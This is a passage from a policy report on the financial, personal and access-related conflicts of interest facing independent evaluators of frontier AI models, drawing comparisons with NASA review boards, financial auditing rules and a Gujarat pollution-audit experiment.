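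Counting donated computing can nearly double a developer's share of an evaluator's resources. Suppose an evaluator has an income of $10 million, of which one developer supplies $2 million, or 20 per cent. If the developer also gives it computing worth $3 million, the evaluator's total resources rise to $13 million and the developer's contribution rises to $5 million, or 38 per cent.

A second hypothetical evaluator refuses the fee and raises all of its $10 million from donors, but accepts the free computing. The developer then supplies $3 million of its $13 million in resources, or 23 per cent. By this measure, it depends on the developer slightly more than an evaluator that takes the $2 million fee and pays for its own computing. Refusing cash still has value, because cash, unlike computing credits, can pay salaries. But an organisation can truthfully say "we take no money from AI companies"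 even if it would have to cut its work sharply if one of those companies withdrew its credits.

Free computing is hard to value. The $3 million figure could overstate the gift, because a developer's list price usually exceeds what the computing costs the developer, and an evaluator that had to pay might run fewer tests. It could also understate the gift, because nobody else sells the use of an unreleased model. Evaluators could mostly address this by reporting, for each developer, the cash received and the list value of any free computing, both as shares of total resources. Readers could then adjust the computing figure themselves.

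### Fees and the next contract

Charging the reviewed company solves the shortage of money, and many people think the company should pay. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues note the argument that AI companies should pay most of the cost because they stand to gain most from advanced models.

Several evaluators charge for their reviews, including Apollo Research, which generally charges a market rate. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers every outside assessor direct payment, free use of its models, or both. Some assessors decline. OpenAI names METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular among its assessors but doesn't list who accepted payment, so a reader of one of their reports has to find out from the assessor. Irregular had also raised $80 million in venture capital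 by September 2025. Its investors will want it to grow, and with so few developers in the market, it may have to do so by selling more to the same ones.

OpenAI never makes payment depend on an assessor's results, and Apollo Research refuses fees that depend on its findings. Neither policy removes an assessor's hope of another contract.

The size of that incentive is easy to underestimate. In another invented example, a developer pays an evaluator $2 million a year, and at the end of each year there is a 90 per cent chance that it renews the contract. Let V be the total fees, in millions of dollars, that the evaluator can expect from the moment of a renewal. It gets 2 for the coming year, and then has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the same position again:

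V = 2 + 0.9V

V = 2 / 0.1 = 20

Each renewal is therefore worth $20 million in expected fees. If a harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal from 90 per cent to 60 per cent, the evaluator loses 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million, in expected fees. That is three years' income from the client, even though no payment under the contract depends on the findings.

This figure assumes that the chance of renewal returns to 90 per cent if the contract survives, and that the evaluator values distant income as highly as next year's. An evaluator that discounted future income by 10 per cent a year would put the loss at about $3 million, still more than a year's fee. Most of the pressure comes from the prospect of a long relationship, since the same fall in the chance of renewal would cost the evaluator $600,000 if there were only one more year of work to win.

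A developer and an evaluator can reduce the evaluator's incentive to please the developer by agreeing on one fairly long term with no renewal. The developer then loses a team that has learned its systems, which matters when those systems are complicated and secret. A less disruptive step is to settle the next contract before the evaluator reports. Readers can ask for the current contract's end date and the date of any renewal. If the evaluator was waiting for a renewal when it wrote its conclusions, readers have reason to examine the wording more closely.

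### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic and Accenture announced their arrangement on 18 September 2026. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, which is more than 280 times the Panel's annual budget. The two sums pay for different things, since the companies are building up teams and methods while the Panel mostly holds meetings. The $1 billion figure is also only an expectation, which either company can revise.

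Anthropic acknowledged that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company considered pooled or government money better, but would fund the work directly because neither yet existed.

Accenture already did a great deal of business with Anthropic. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, training on its Claude models for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and access to its programming tool, Claude Code, for tens of thousands of Accenture developers. Anthropic said the companies also planned to invest together in a centre inside Accenture to design new AI products for clients. TechInformed's *Accenture, Anthropic expand Claude partnership with 30,000 employee training program* included a description of the rollout as Anthropic's largest ever.

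Accenture therefore earns money by helping clients adopt the models it has agreed to test. If its evaluators found a serious flaw in Claude's safeguards, Accenture's sales could suffer. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose letter came out the same day as the announcement, rules out other significant business between an evaluator and the developer. On any ordinary reading, Accenture fails that condition.

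Accenture does much better on financial dependence, which Anthropic also lists among the things an evaluator should avoid. Accenture's revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. Even if all of Anthropic's $200 million a year went to the firm as fees, that would be about 0.3 per cent of its revenue, so losing the contract would have little effect on it.

The Enron case suggests that such a small percentage should give little reassurance. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. That was well under 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners who handled Enron depended on the client far more than the firm did. The equivalent questions for Accenture are how much of the income of Faculty, the business leading the evaluations, comes from Anthropic, and whether Faculty's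 managers' bonuses depend on keeping the contract. Accenture could answer both without revealing any secret about Claude.

Accenture signed a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the December deal with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Having both partnerships makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it also gives the firm a broad interest in clients continuing to buy AI. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reported that Accenture's shares rose 7 per cent in extended trading. This suggests investors liked the evaluation business too, though one evening's trading is weak evidence.

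The best defence of the deal is that large-scale evaluation needs money. METR's team inside Anthropic and Apollo Research's team inside OpenAI have six people each, and AI companies employ thousands. Following training, internal use and safeguards at several developers at once would take hundreds of specialists, who have to be hired and trained, and donors have not shown that they will pay for that. Accenture can recruit on that scale and knows how businesses use AI. This is a good argument for large budgets and for developers bearing much of the cost, but a weaker one for giving the work to a firm that also sells the developer's products. Anthropic could have sent the same money to an evaluator without that business, or helped to create one.

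### Government contracts

When a government hires the evaluator, the developer doesn't pay the fee and specialists still do the work. This idea was under discussion in Washington before embedded evaluation existed. In *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) favoured more federal support for independent auditing, including research funding, prizes, datasets and computing.

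Public money for computing would be especially useful. If a government bought the tokens at the normal price, the second invented evaluator, which has $10 million from donors, would see its financial dependence on the developer fall from 23 per cent to zero. It would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

Thurnherr and colleagues compare several routes for developing evaluations, and much of their reasoning also applies to running them. Government institutes that do the work themselves are independent of companies and have access to classified information, but this route is expensive and doesn't help an outside profession grow. Joint work with contractors brings in specialists and keeps oversight fairly easy, but takes more coordination. Grants leave outside teams free to experiment, but give the funder less control over quality. The memo also draws on a study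 of auditing in nine other industries, which found that public bodies, or private auditors they appoint, tend to be more involved where risks are high and information is sensitive, as they are in AI testing for biological or cyber weapons.

A government contract can still compromise a review. Officials may prefer good news about their own country's AI industry, or cancel the work after an election. METR has some protection because its money comes from donors as well as British and European public funds, so no single government can close it by cancelling a contract. A sensible contract would fix the questions and the deadline in advance, guarantee payment whatever the findings, and let the evaluator say publicly if the government ended the work early.

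### An experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how payment affects honesty comes from industrial pollution audits in India. In Gujarat, plants likely to pollute heavily had to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested an alternative with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

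Under the new system, the researchers changed several things over two years:

- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- they paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate meant to cover a proper audit
- independent engineers remeasured a random sample of the auditors' readings
- in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings

The researchers also had engineers measure emissions at plants under the old system, so they could compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups. The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, when 59 per cent actually did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit.

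Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully only at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters.

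The results in Gujarat can't be credited to pooled funding alone. Random assignment meant auditors no longer had to please the next client, central payment stopped plants from withholding fees, the flat rate let auditors afford careful work, and the rechecks made false readings risky. The experiment introduced nearly all of these changes together, so nobody can say how much central payment would have achieved by itself. The accuracy bonus was added a year later, but no control group received everything except the bonus. The experiment therefore offers little evidence that a pool would work if developers could still choose their evaluators and nobody rechecked the findings.

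The problem is similar in AI, but the remedy is harder to apply. In both fields, the reviewed company commonly picks and pays the reviewer, and hopes of repeat business can affect what the reviewer writes. In Gujarat, a second engineer could check a reading by putting a probe into the same chimney. An AI evaluator can rerun a test if the developer keeps the same version of the model available, but can't remeasure a judgment about whether a model might one day deceive its makers. Evaluators who want to please a client can also choose an easier test or soften a conclusion instead of inventing numbers, and rechecking the scores would miss both.

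Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, many auditors who could do much the same job, and a regulator with power to punish polluters. Advanced AI has a handful of developers and few qualified evaluators, and evaluators' reports often don't go to anyone who can penalise the developer. Random assignment would therefore be harder, and developers might respond less to the reports. Rechecks are the easiest part to copy now. A funder could pay a second team to repeat a random sample of the first team's tests and publish how often the results differed.

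### Designing a pool for AI

Tech Policy Press proposes that the leading AI companies contribute to a common AI Assessment Fund, which would pay for checking their models. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, would bring together the founding members and provide the first money, perhaps by enlarging a safety fund it already runs. Each company's contribution could rise with its investment in general-purpose AI.

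The advantage of pooled funding over direct fees is clearest when a company objects to a report and stops paying. Suppose five developers contribute equally to a pool that pays an evaluator $2 million a year. If one leaves after a harsh report and nobody fills the gap, the evaluator loses $400,000, rather than the whole $2 million it would have lost under a direct contract. But if contributions are proportional to spending and the largest developer supplies half the pool, its departure costs the evaluator $1 million. A fair formula can therefore give the most leverage to the company that most needs watching. The fund could limit this by capping each contributor's share or requiring several years' notice before a company stops paying. A compulsory levy would be stronger, but only a government can impose one.

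Who controls the fund matters as much as the formula. AI companies compete, but they share an interest in avoiding findings that would frighten customers or bring strict laws. If they governed the fund, it would protect an evaluator from one angry developer but not from all of them together. The Frontier Model Forum could reasonably supply the starting money, but its members should not hold a majority on the committee that awards contracts. Publishing each award, along with the names of unsuccessful applicants who agree to be named, would help outsiders see whether strict evaluators were being turned down.

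Even a well-governed pool could become a problem if it were the only source of money, because an evaluator it turned down would have no other funder. Donors and governments should therefore keep funding some evaluators separately. A pool also would not remove the developer's power over evidence. For example, Anthropic could redact most of what METR found most informative without paying METR anything.

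A developer that wants an outside review this year, before a fund exists, can pay the fees for the whole term in advance to an independent escrow agent, which holds the money and releases it when the evaluator delivers its work, whatever the conclusions. The developer then could not delay or withhold payment because it disliked a draft. The evaluator might still hope for another contract, so the agreement should also state whether and how soon the developer may hire the same team again.

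## Checking reviewers for personal and business conflicts

An escrow account protects an evaluator's fee, but it can't stop an individual reviewer from owning shares in the developer or hoping to work there. Someone has to ask reviewers about such ties and decide how to handle each one. The reviewer can disclose the tie and continue, end it (by selling the shares, for instance), or step aside from the work it affects (recusal). Some systems also grant waivers, which are written permissions to take part despite a known conflict.

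NASA's Panel works under a law that generally makes conflicted members step aside. AI evaluators rely mostly on disclosure.

### Federal ethics law and the Panel

Most Panel members are special government employees, so federal ethics law covers their part-time service. They file a confidential report with NASA's ethics officials, listing their assets, sources of income, debts, outside positions and any agreements about future work.

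The central rule, section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, is a criminal statute that forbids officials to work on a particular government matter if they have a financial interest in the outcome. The ban also applies to the interests of an official's spouse, minor children and outside employer, and of any organisation with which the official is negotiating for a job. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years for a wilful breach.

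A Panel member who owns a large block of shares in a company that is building a lunar lander may not help write the Panel's findings on that lander, even if she has told all her colleagues about the shares and her engineering is faultless. She can sell the shares, stay out of the discussion or ask for a waiver. Federal regulations exempt listed shares worth up to $15,000. They also let members of advisory committees discuss general policies that affect their employer in the same way as the rest of its industry.

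The rule on past jobs is milder and carries no criminal penalty. An official who worked for a company within the last year should stay out of matters involving the company if a reasonable person would question her impartiality, unless an ethics official decides otherwise.

The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Final Memorandum on the Standing Review Board* (2008) quotes the conflict-of-interest waiver for advisory committee members, which requires the official responsible for the appointment to read the member's financial report and certify in writing that the need for her services "outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest". The Administrator appoints the Panel's members, so the head of the reviewed agency also has a say in which conflicts to waive. He could grant a waiver to a friendly member who owns shares and deny one to a critic who does. The public can at least request a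 copy of the waiver, which makes favouritism easier to spot.

Even this system depends on members recognising their own conflicts. NASA Office of Inspector General (2012) reported on allegations that members of a NASA-supervised committee had broken conflict-of-interest laws, and recommended that NASA do more to help members identify potential conflicts.

### A third of the outsiders had conflicts

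NASA checked some of its other reviewers much less strictly. In the 2000s, its Constellation programme was developing rockets, spacesuits and the Orion crew capsule for a return to the Moon. NASA set up a Standing Review Board for the programme and one for each main project. The boards assessed designs, costs, schedules and risks, and managers had to consider their reports before moving a project to its next stage. Under NASA's own rules, no board member should have a stake in the outcome.

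NASA's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, found that 6 of the Orion board's 19 members worked for companies with Orion contracts. Four of them also owned shares in their employers. One member worked for Lockheed Martin, which was building the capsule. The chair was a senior vice president of SAIC, a contractor that supplied engineering and safety services to the project. The Associated Press's *Inspector General* (2008) identified him as Ed Gibson, a former Skylab astronaut.

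The chair had disclosed his job and his shares, and he gave NASA several reasons not to worry about them: SAIC made no decisions about the programme, he had never worked in the part of SAIC that served Orion, the company would not let him discuss Orion with the people who worked there, and he had signed a nondisclosure statement. NASA's review office accepted these reasons and judged every candidate independent "in fact and appearance". It relied entirely on a form the candidates filled in about themselves and didn't consult NASA's lawyers. A NASA attorney who routinely advised the office later said he would have seen the chair's answers as a problem.

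NASA had also hired the board's outside members as consultants through a purchasing agreement with SAIC, so Orion's reviewers worked under contract to one of Orion's suppliers. It also meant that they were not federal employees, so section 208 did not apply to them. If NASA had set up the board as a federal advisory committee, as the Inspector General believed the law required, the members would probably have become special government employees, subject to full financial disclosure and section 208's criminal penalties.

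In response to the chair's assurances, the Inspector General said that firewalls and nondisclosure agreements "do not remedy personal bias". They keep information from leaking, but a chair who never mentions Orion to his colleagues still knows that his company earns money from it. This reasoning applies well beyond NASA. For example, an AI evaluator's promise to keep a developer's secrets is not evidence that the evaluator is impartial.

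A later, wider audit, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Constellation Standing Review Boards Established Without Due Regard for Member Independence* (2009), found conflicts on every board it examined.

| Board | Members from outside government | Members with conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Constellation programme | 12 | 4 |
| Ares rocket | 10 | 2 |
| Spacesuits and spacewalk equipment | 8 | 2 |
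| Ground operations | 13 | 6 |
| Mission operations | 8 | 1 |
| Orion capsule | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 66 | 21 |

For these figures, the auditors counted anyone who worked for any Constellation contractor as having a conflict, even if the contractor served a different project, because the projects depended on each other. A narrower definition would have produced fewer conflicts. The auditors did not show that any member had softened a finding, but they complained that NASA had no assurance either way.

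### Good questions that nobody checked

Seven members did not disclose on their forms that their employers were receiving money from the programme or competing for its work. The auditors found these omissions by comparing the forms with the members' biographies, NASA's procurement records and company websites. NASA could have made the same checks before appointing anyone.

Candidates had to name an employer on the form only if it received money from the programme under review. An engineer at a large company may not know about all its contracts, so an honest candidate could easily get this wrong. Federal employees must list every source of earned income above $200 a year, and an ethics official decides which ones matter. This approach is better for any reviewer's form because reviewers report facts they know and somebody else judges whether there is a conflict.

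NASA's form was otherwise demanding. NASA asked candidates whether they had ever worked for the programme or one of its contractors, whether they were discussing a job with a company that could benefit, and whether the review might benefit a relative, friend or business partner. These are most of the questions that critics now want AI evaluators to answer. A contractor's vice president still became chair, because the office that read the answers did not treat them as disqualifying.

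The spacesuit board shows how a conflict can harm people outside the review. Two of its members worked for companies that joined a team bidding to make the suits, and the board had seen information that NASA had not released to bidders. One member, the president of Cimarron Software Services, stepped aside in July 2007, when his company began negotiating with a bidder. The other, an analyst at Honeywell, took part in another review in May 2008. The auditors found no sign that he had told the board's chair about the conflict or that NASA had checked for one.

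In June 2008 NASA awarded the contract to the team that included both companies. The losing bidder protested, partly because of the board members, and NASA terminated the contract and reopened the bidding. NASA cited a compliance problem in the procurement, and investigators could not confirm that a board member had used inside information to influence the award. Still, a simple check of employers could have prevented the losing bidder's plausible grievance.

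### NASA's defence and its retreat

NASA at first refused to suspend the six Orion members. It said it had taken unspecified steps to make the board's membership legal and proper, and that breaking up the board would harm the project. It also argued that the law on advisory committees no longer applied, because it had told the members to give individual opinions instead of a joint one. The Inspector General replied that people who advise separately are no longer a board and can't produce an integrated conclusion, which was much of the reason for having a board.

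NASA changed course within a year. According to NASA Office of Inspector General's *Addendum to Final Memorandum on the Standing Review Board* (2009), NASA paused the Constellation boards in November 2008, deactivated the Orion board and began re-examining its members. It also drafted a policy with regular checks, plans for managing conflicts and a procedure for waivers. NASA agreed that ethics officials would sign off on each member and that it would repeat the check every year. The boards outlived the Constellation programme, and NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Standing Review Board Practices* (2025) covers their practices.

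A NASA spokesman, David Steitz, had told the Associated Press that most aerospace experts work either for NASA or for its contractors, so the agency regularly faced this problem. AI companies and safety officials similarly told Curi that the AI research world is small. This explanation is partly true, but it is a weak general excuse, because even under the auditors' broad definition, 45 of the 66 outside members in the table above had no conflict. NASA found independent experts for about two-thirds of these seats, so it could probably have found one to chair the Orion board.

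### What AEF-1 asks

AI evaluators have no equivalent of section 208. The nearest thing to a common rule is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard for independent third-party evaluation. The forum is a group of twelve research organisations, METR among them, so its members are testing themselves against a standard that their own group wrote. AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages and includes a checklist, which METR has published with its reports. Four of its provisions bear on conflicts:

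- **Control (section 2.2).** The developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- **Disclosure (section 2.4).** The evaluator must have clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.
- **Equity (section 2.4, item 3).** The disclosures must include ownership stakes, such as a stake that the developer's competitor holds in the evaluator.
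- **Employment (section 2.4, item 5).** The evaluator must say whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor.

The provision on control sets a condition the evaluator must meet, but section 2.4 only requires disclosure. An evaluator could send a team full of shareholders and still comply with section 2.4 by disclosing their shares.

Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the fullest criticism in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, arguing that the standard is full of loopholes that other fields closed long ago. He points out that nearly all of its 39 references are about AI, and that it ignores a large literature on conflicts of interest. His main complaint is about the word "simultaneously", which lets reviewers truthfully answer no if they left the developer last month, just finished consulting for it, or have an offer to consult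 for it. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

He gives two examples of past work:

- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI and joined METR, and his own post about the move dates from September 2025. METR's review of OpenAI and three other companies began about five months later. METR credited him under "Evaluations and infrastructure", but its AEF-1 checklist did not mention his old job.
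- Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could be used for persuasion, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety report on the model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a report for the evaluator Transluce that assessed GPT-4o's behaviour on mental health.

Cunningham's case is probably the stronger one, since a federal official with such a recent job would normally have needed permission to take part. Hewitt's case is slightly different, because someone who helped assess a model before release might later find it awkward to report that the assessment missed something. Persuasion and mental health are different enough, though, that the overlap may be small. Bak-Coleman found both connections in public documents, so neither man hid his past, but readers should not have to search reviewers' personal websites to learn where they used to work.

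The wording of AEF-1 supports him on the employment question, but he makes the standard as a whole sound slightly weaker than it is. The general duty in section 2.4 covers all "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", which could easily include a recent job or a pending offer. But it leaves evaluators to decide what is relevant. Two honest organisations could therefore disclose different things, and a reader who sees no disclosure can't tell whether there was nothing to disclose.

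### METR's policy and the job talks

The evaluators Apollo Research and METR also have their own policies. METR promises to mitigate conflicts where it can and to disclose in its reports any that remain. Its policy gives staff a test, which Bak-Coleman quotes in an earlier post. Staff write down the full details of a colleague's conflict and what that colleague contributed to the work, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

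The test is good because it covers kinds of conflict that a checklist might omit. Its weakness is that METR's staff have to imagine the outsider, and people who know a colleague to be honest will tend to imagine an outsider who agrees. METR could easily fix this by showing the written details to a few people who don't work there.

When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one of the evaluators had been discussing a job with the company. Bak-Coleman points out that the assessment's checklist nevertheless recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. The answer was correct, since the evaluator did not yet work there. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosures that METR published with the assessment. Disclosure worked as it should here, because METR told readers something the checklist did not cover, even though critics could use it against METR.

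But disclosure left readers to decide how much the job talks mattered, which was hard because Anthropic's redactions made them rely more than usual on the evaluators' judgment. When readers can't check the evidence, they depend mostly on the reviewers' impartiality, so reviewers need to be freer of conflicts.

Job talks can also give a reviewer a larger incentive to soften a report than shares do, though shares get more attention. Suppose a reviewer earns $200,000 a year, owns $100,000 of the developer's shares and is discussing a job there that pays $500,000. If a harsh report lowers the share price by 2 per cent, she loses $2,000. If it also lowers her chance of getting the job from 50 to 30 per cent, she loses 0.2 × $300,000, or $60,000, in expected pay in the first year alone. A rule that made her sell the shares but ignored the job talks would leave nearly all the incentive in place.

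An evaluator could remove anyone who starts such talks from the assessment until the talks end. The developer can also help by delaying the talks. Anthropic, the other party in this case, could have waited until METR had published.

### A stake held by a competitor

AEF-1's rule on control covers only the developer under review. Bak-Coleman objects that OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, and vice versa, without breaking the rule. The text supports his objection, though he acknowledges that the equity item would still require the evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake.

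Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025, as part of a $50 million funding round. Bak-Coleman says the public announcements establish the investment and the assessment agreement but don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He leaves open whether Anthropic still holds the stake.

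A small investor usually can't tell a company what to write, but a competitor's stake in an evaluator raises two concerns that the developer's own stake does not. Anthropic might gain from findings that embarrass OpenAI, so the bias could make Goodfire's report too harsh. Goodfire's people inside OpenAI will also see plans that Anthropic would like to know about. NASA's spacesuit board had this second problem when its members' employers turned out to be bidding for the work. OpenAI presumably knew about the investment and accepted it, but readers of Goodfire's findings should also know about it, including its size and whether it brings a board seat or a right to information.

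The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a medical guideline panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one in the guideline. The member may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could use the same rule, letting a person with ties to a competitor explain a technical point but not decide the report's conclusions.

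### Relatives, friends and a shared office

For family members, AEF-1 concentrates on direct equity held by a spouse, partner or dependant. Bak-Coleman invents a reviewer who gives his shares in a company to his sister, leaves to found an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity, and then assesses the company while his sister offers him a job there. He argues that no specific question on the checklist would catch any of this. The example is exaggerated, but its first step is realistic, because a reviewer can easily get around a rule that covers only spouses and dependants by giving shares to a sibling. US rules for financial auditors also cover parents, siblings and adult children, though mainly when the relative has a key financial job at the client or owns a very large stake.

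A question about equity also doesn't address the case of the OpenAI investigator whose husband had joined the board of the company's foundation. A spouse can hold a powerful position without owning shares, so a form should cover relatives' jobs and board seats as well as their investments.

Friendship is harder to regulate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. In the same statement, METR says it works from a shared research centre, Constellation (unrelated to NASA's former programme of that name), which hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges praises METR's candour but thinks the statement understates the problem. He argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she audited would have to step aside, and that METR's staff would mostly be working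 among their friends or their boss's friends.

Gyges adds that ties among managers matter because managers control reviewers' careers. His example is Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. The funder financed the organisation that METR was spun out of. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its tie with the funder.

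The comparison with accountants is partly right. US auditing rules don't specifically ban reviewing a friend or a former partner, but they do require that a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgment. In 2016 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, used its independence rules against the accounting firm Ernst & Young because one partner had become too close a friend of a client's finance chief and another had a romantic relationship with a client's chief accountant. The firm paid $9.3 million to settle. An auditor with ties like those Gyges describes could therefore be in trouble, though a fine is much more likely than the prison sentence he imagines.

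His conclusion that METR was never meaningfully independent goes further than his evidence. "Some staff" have these ties, but he does not show that they include the people who assessed Anthropic. METR also published findings in November that were unfavorable to Anthropic, including that the company's August risk report had understated how fast AI was accelerating its research. Still, a general statement about "some staff" is too vague to be reassuring. For each assessment, METR could say, without publishing names, whether anyone on the team or any manager above them has lived with, has dated or is a close friend of someone at the company who has a stake in the result.

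Moving to another office would be cheap and visible, but the friendships would remain. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review it publicly for conflicts. Accountants could easily verify shareholdings, past employers and outside income, the areas where NASA's self-completed forms went wrong. They would have more trouble assessing friendships, because even the people involved may disagree about how close they are.

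### One reviewer under four sets of rules

A hypothetical case shows how these systems differ. A reviewer's team is about to review a developer where she worked until eight months ago. Her husband holds $100,000 of the company's shares, and she is discussing a new job there.

| Tie | Federal ethics law, if she were a special government employee | AEF-1 | METR's policy | US rules for financial auditors |
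|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the developer eight months ago | Bar, unless an ethics official allows it | No specific rule, but a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts | Disclose, if METR can't mitigate it | Bar from auditing any period when she worked there |
| Husband owns shares | Bar, unless she gets a waiver | Disclose | Disclose, if METR can't mitigate it | Bar, however few the shares |
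| Discussing a job there | Bar, unless she gets a waiver | No specific rule, but the same general duty | Disclose, if METR can't mitigate it | Bar until the talks end |

Any one of these ties would normally keep her off a federal review or a financial audit, but under AEF-1 she could work on the evaluation despite having all three. METR might well remove her, since its policy is to prefer mitigating conflicts to disclosing them, but that would depend on its judgment.

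The federal rules are less strict than they look because they allow waivers. If a reviewer with a conflict were the only person in the country who understood a certain kind of test, the official who appointed her could certify this and let her take part. Auditors need this exception less, because a large accounting firm can usually find another accountant.

The auditors' rule on past jobs is also more precise than a fixed waiting period. It bars people from auditing accounts for any period when they worked for the client, which keeps them from reviewing their own work. In AI, a similar rule would bar a former employee from reviewing any model she helped build or safeguard she helped design, even if she left three years ago, but she could review other things sooner than a fixed waiting period would allow.

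### The cost of stricter rules

The argument against copying the rules in the stricter columns is that a ban would exclude too many of the few available experts. How many it excludes depends on how it is written. Suppose 100 people in the world can do this work, and 60 of them left one of five developers in the past two years, 12 from each. A ban on recent employees reviewing any developer would leave 40 people. A ban on reviewing only their own former employer would leave 88 for each review. The narrower rule removes the most obvious conflict while excluding a fifth as many people, and former employees of competitors can disclose their past employment instead.

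Barring people with conflicts from drafting conclusions would be harder for an individual review team. METR has about 35 employees and six people inside Anthropic, and former Anthropic staff may understand its systems best. They could still explain those systems to the team without drafting its conclusions, just as cardiologists with ties to a competitor can contribute their expertise in the same way.

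Limits on shareholding are simpler. One proposal for AI auditing would forbid lead auditors to hold direct equity in the companies they audit, and Anthropic already says its evaluators should hold none of its shares. Direct equity means shares a person owns herself, not shares held through a broad investment fund, which anyone with a pension would find hard to avoid. Limiting the rule to lead auditors would leave out the colleagues who run the tests and write the first drafts. With a team of six, there is little reason not to cover everyone, along with their spouses and dependants.

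The main difficulty with requiring reviewers to sell their shares is that AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which employees of private companies often can't sell freely. A former employee may therefore be unable to comply quickly. Until she can sell, she can work on reviews of other developers, provided she discloses her holding. Giving the shares to a relative should not count as selling them.

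Restricting where reviewers work after they leave is more awkward than screening them when they join. US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before they take a job at a bank they have examined. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited bank supervisors as a precedent when he promised to admit embedded evaluators to the AI company. The rule for auditors restricts the firm instead. If someone from the audit team takes one of the client's top finance jobs within a year, the firm can't audit that client for a time. Other accounting firms can take over the audit, but a similar rule in AI might disqualify the only evaluator able to do the job.

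A developer can commit, in its agreement with the evaluator, not to offer jobs to the review team until some months after the report comes out. For an evaluator in California, this is more practical than making its staff promise not to join the developer, because state law voids most agreements that stop people from taking a new job. Lawyers would need to keep this commitment narrow, since broad agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff can break competition law.

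Rotating reviewers limits their familiarity with the people they assess, which disclosure forms can't measure. US rules require the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years and stay off that audit for another five. Embedded evaluators eat lunch with the people they assess, so they would probably need to rotate much sooner, perhaps after a year. But an evaluator who moves straight from Anthropic to OpenAI takes one company's secrets to its competitor. Replacing evaluators with colleagues who have not recently worked inside any developer would be safer, but that again requires a larger staff than most evaluation organizations have.

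When no reviewer is free of conflicts, the federal waiver is a better model than leaving the conflict undisclosed or banning all conflicted reviewers. The evaluator would publish a short statement of the reviewer's tie, the work she did, why nobody else could do it, and who approved her participation. The approver should not work for the evaluator or the developer, since both would like the review to go ahead.

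## Securing access to the evidence

A reviewer with no conflicts of interest can still reach the wrong conclusion if she sees too little evidence. Even with enough evidence, she can hold back criticism because the organisation that gave her access could withdraw it. Wider access gives her more evidence but also more to lose. For example, an evaluator with a desk and a laptop at the developer's office has to consider whether she would still have them next month if she criticised the developer.

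### What the Panel's access rests on

The Panel has no legal power to demand a document or make anyone answer a question. Its statute requires it to review the studies and plans that NASA refers to it. For everything else, it relies on custom and NASA's help. Managers brief the members at quarterly meetings and during visits to NASA centres and contractors, which NASA staff arrange.

Most of the members are special government employees, and it is a crime for government employees to leak companies' trade secrets. NASA can therefore show them a contractor's confidential data a little more safely than it could show an ordinary visitor.

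But NASA may lack some of the information the Panel needs, and its managers may not share everything they have. The Panel met the second problem with the commercial crew programme, under which Boeing and SpaceX developed capsules to carry astronauts to the space station. In its annual report for 2014, the Panel complained that it couldn't offer an informed opinion on whether the programme was safe enough because NASA's managers had not been open with it. It compared the poor communication to failings that investigators had found behind the losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia. The managers may have said little partly because NASA spent much of that year choosing between rival bids, and procurement rules limit what an agency can reveal during a competition. A year later the Panel reported that communication had improved.

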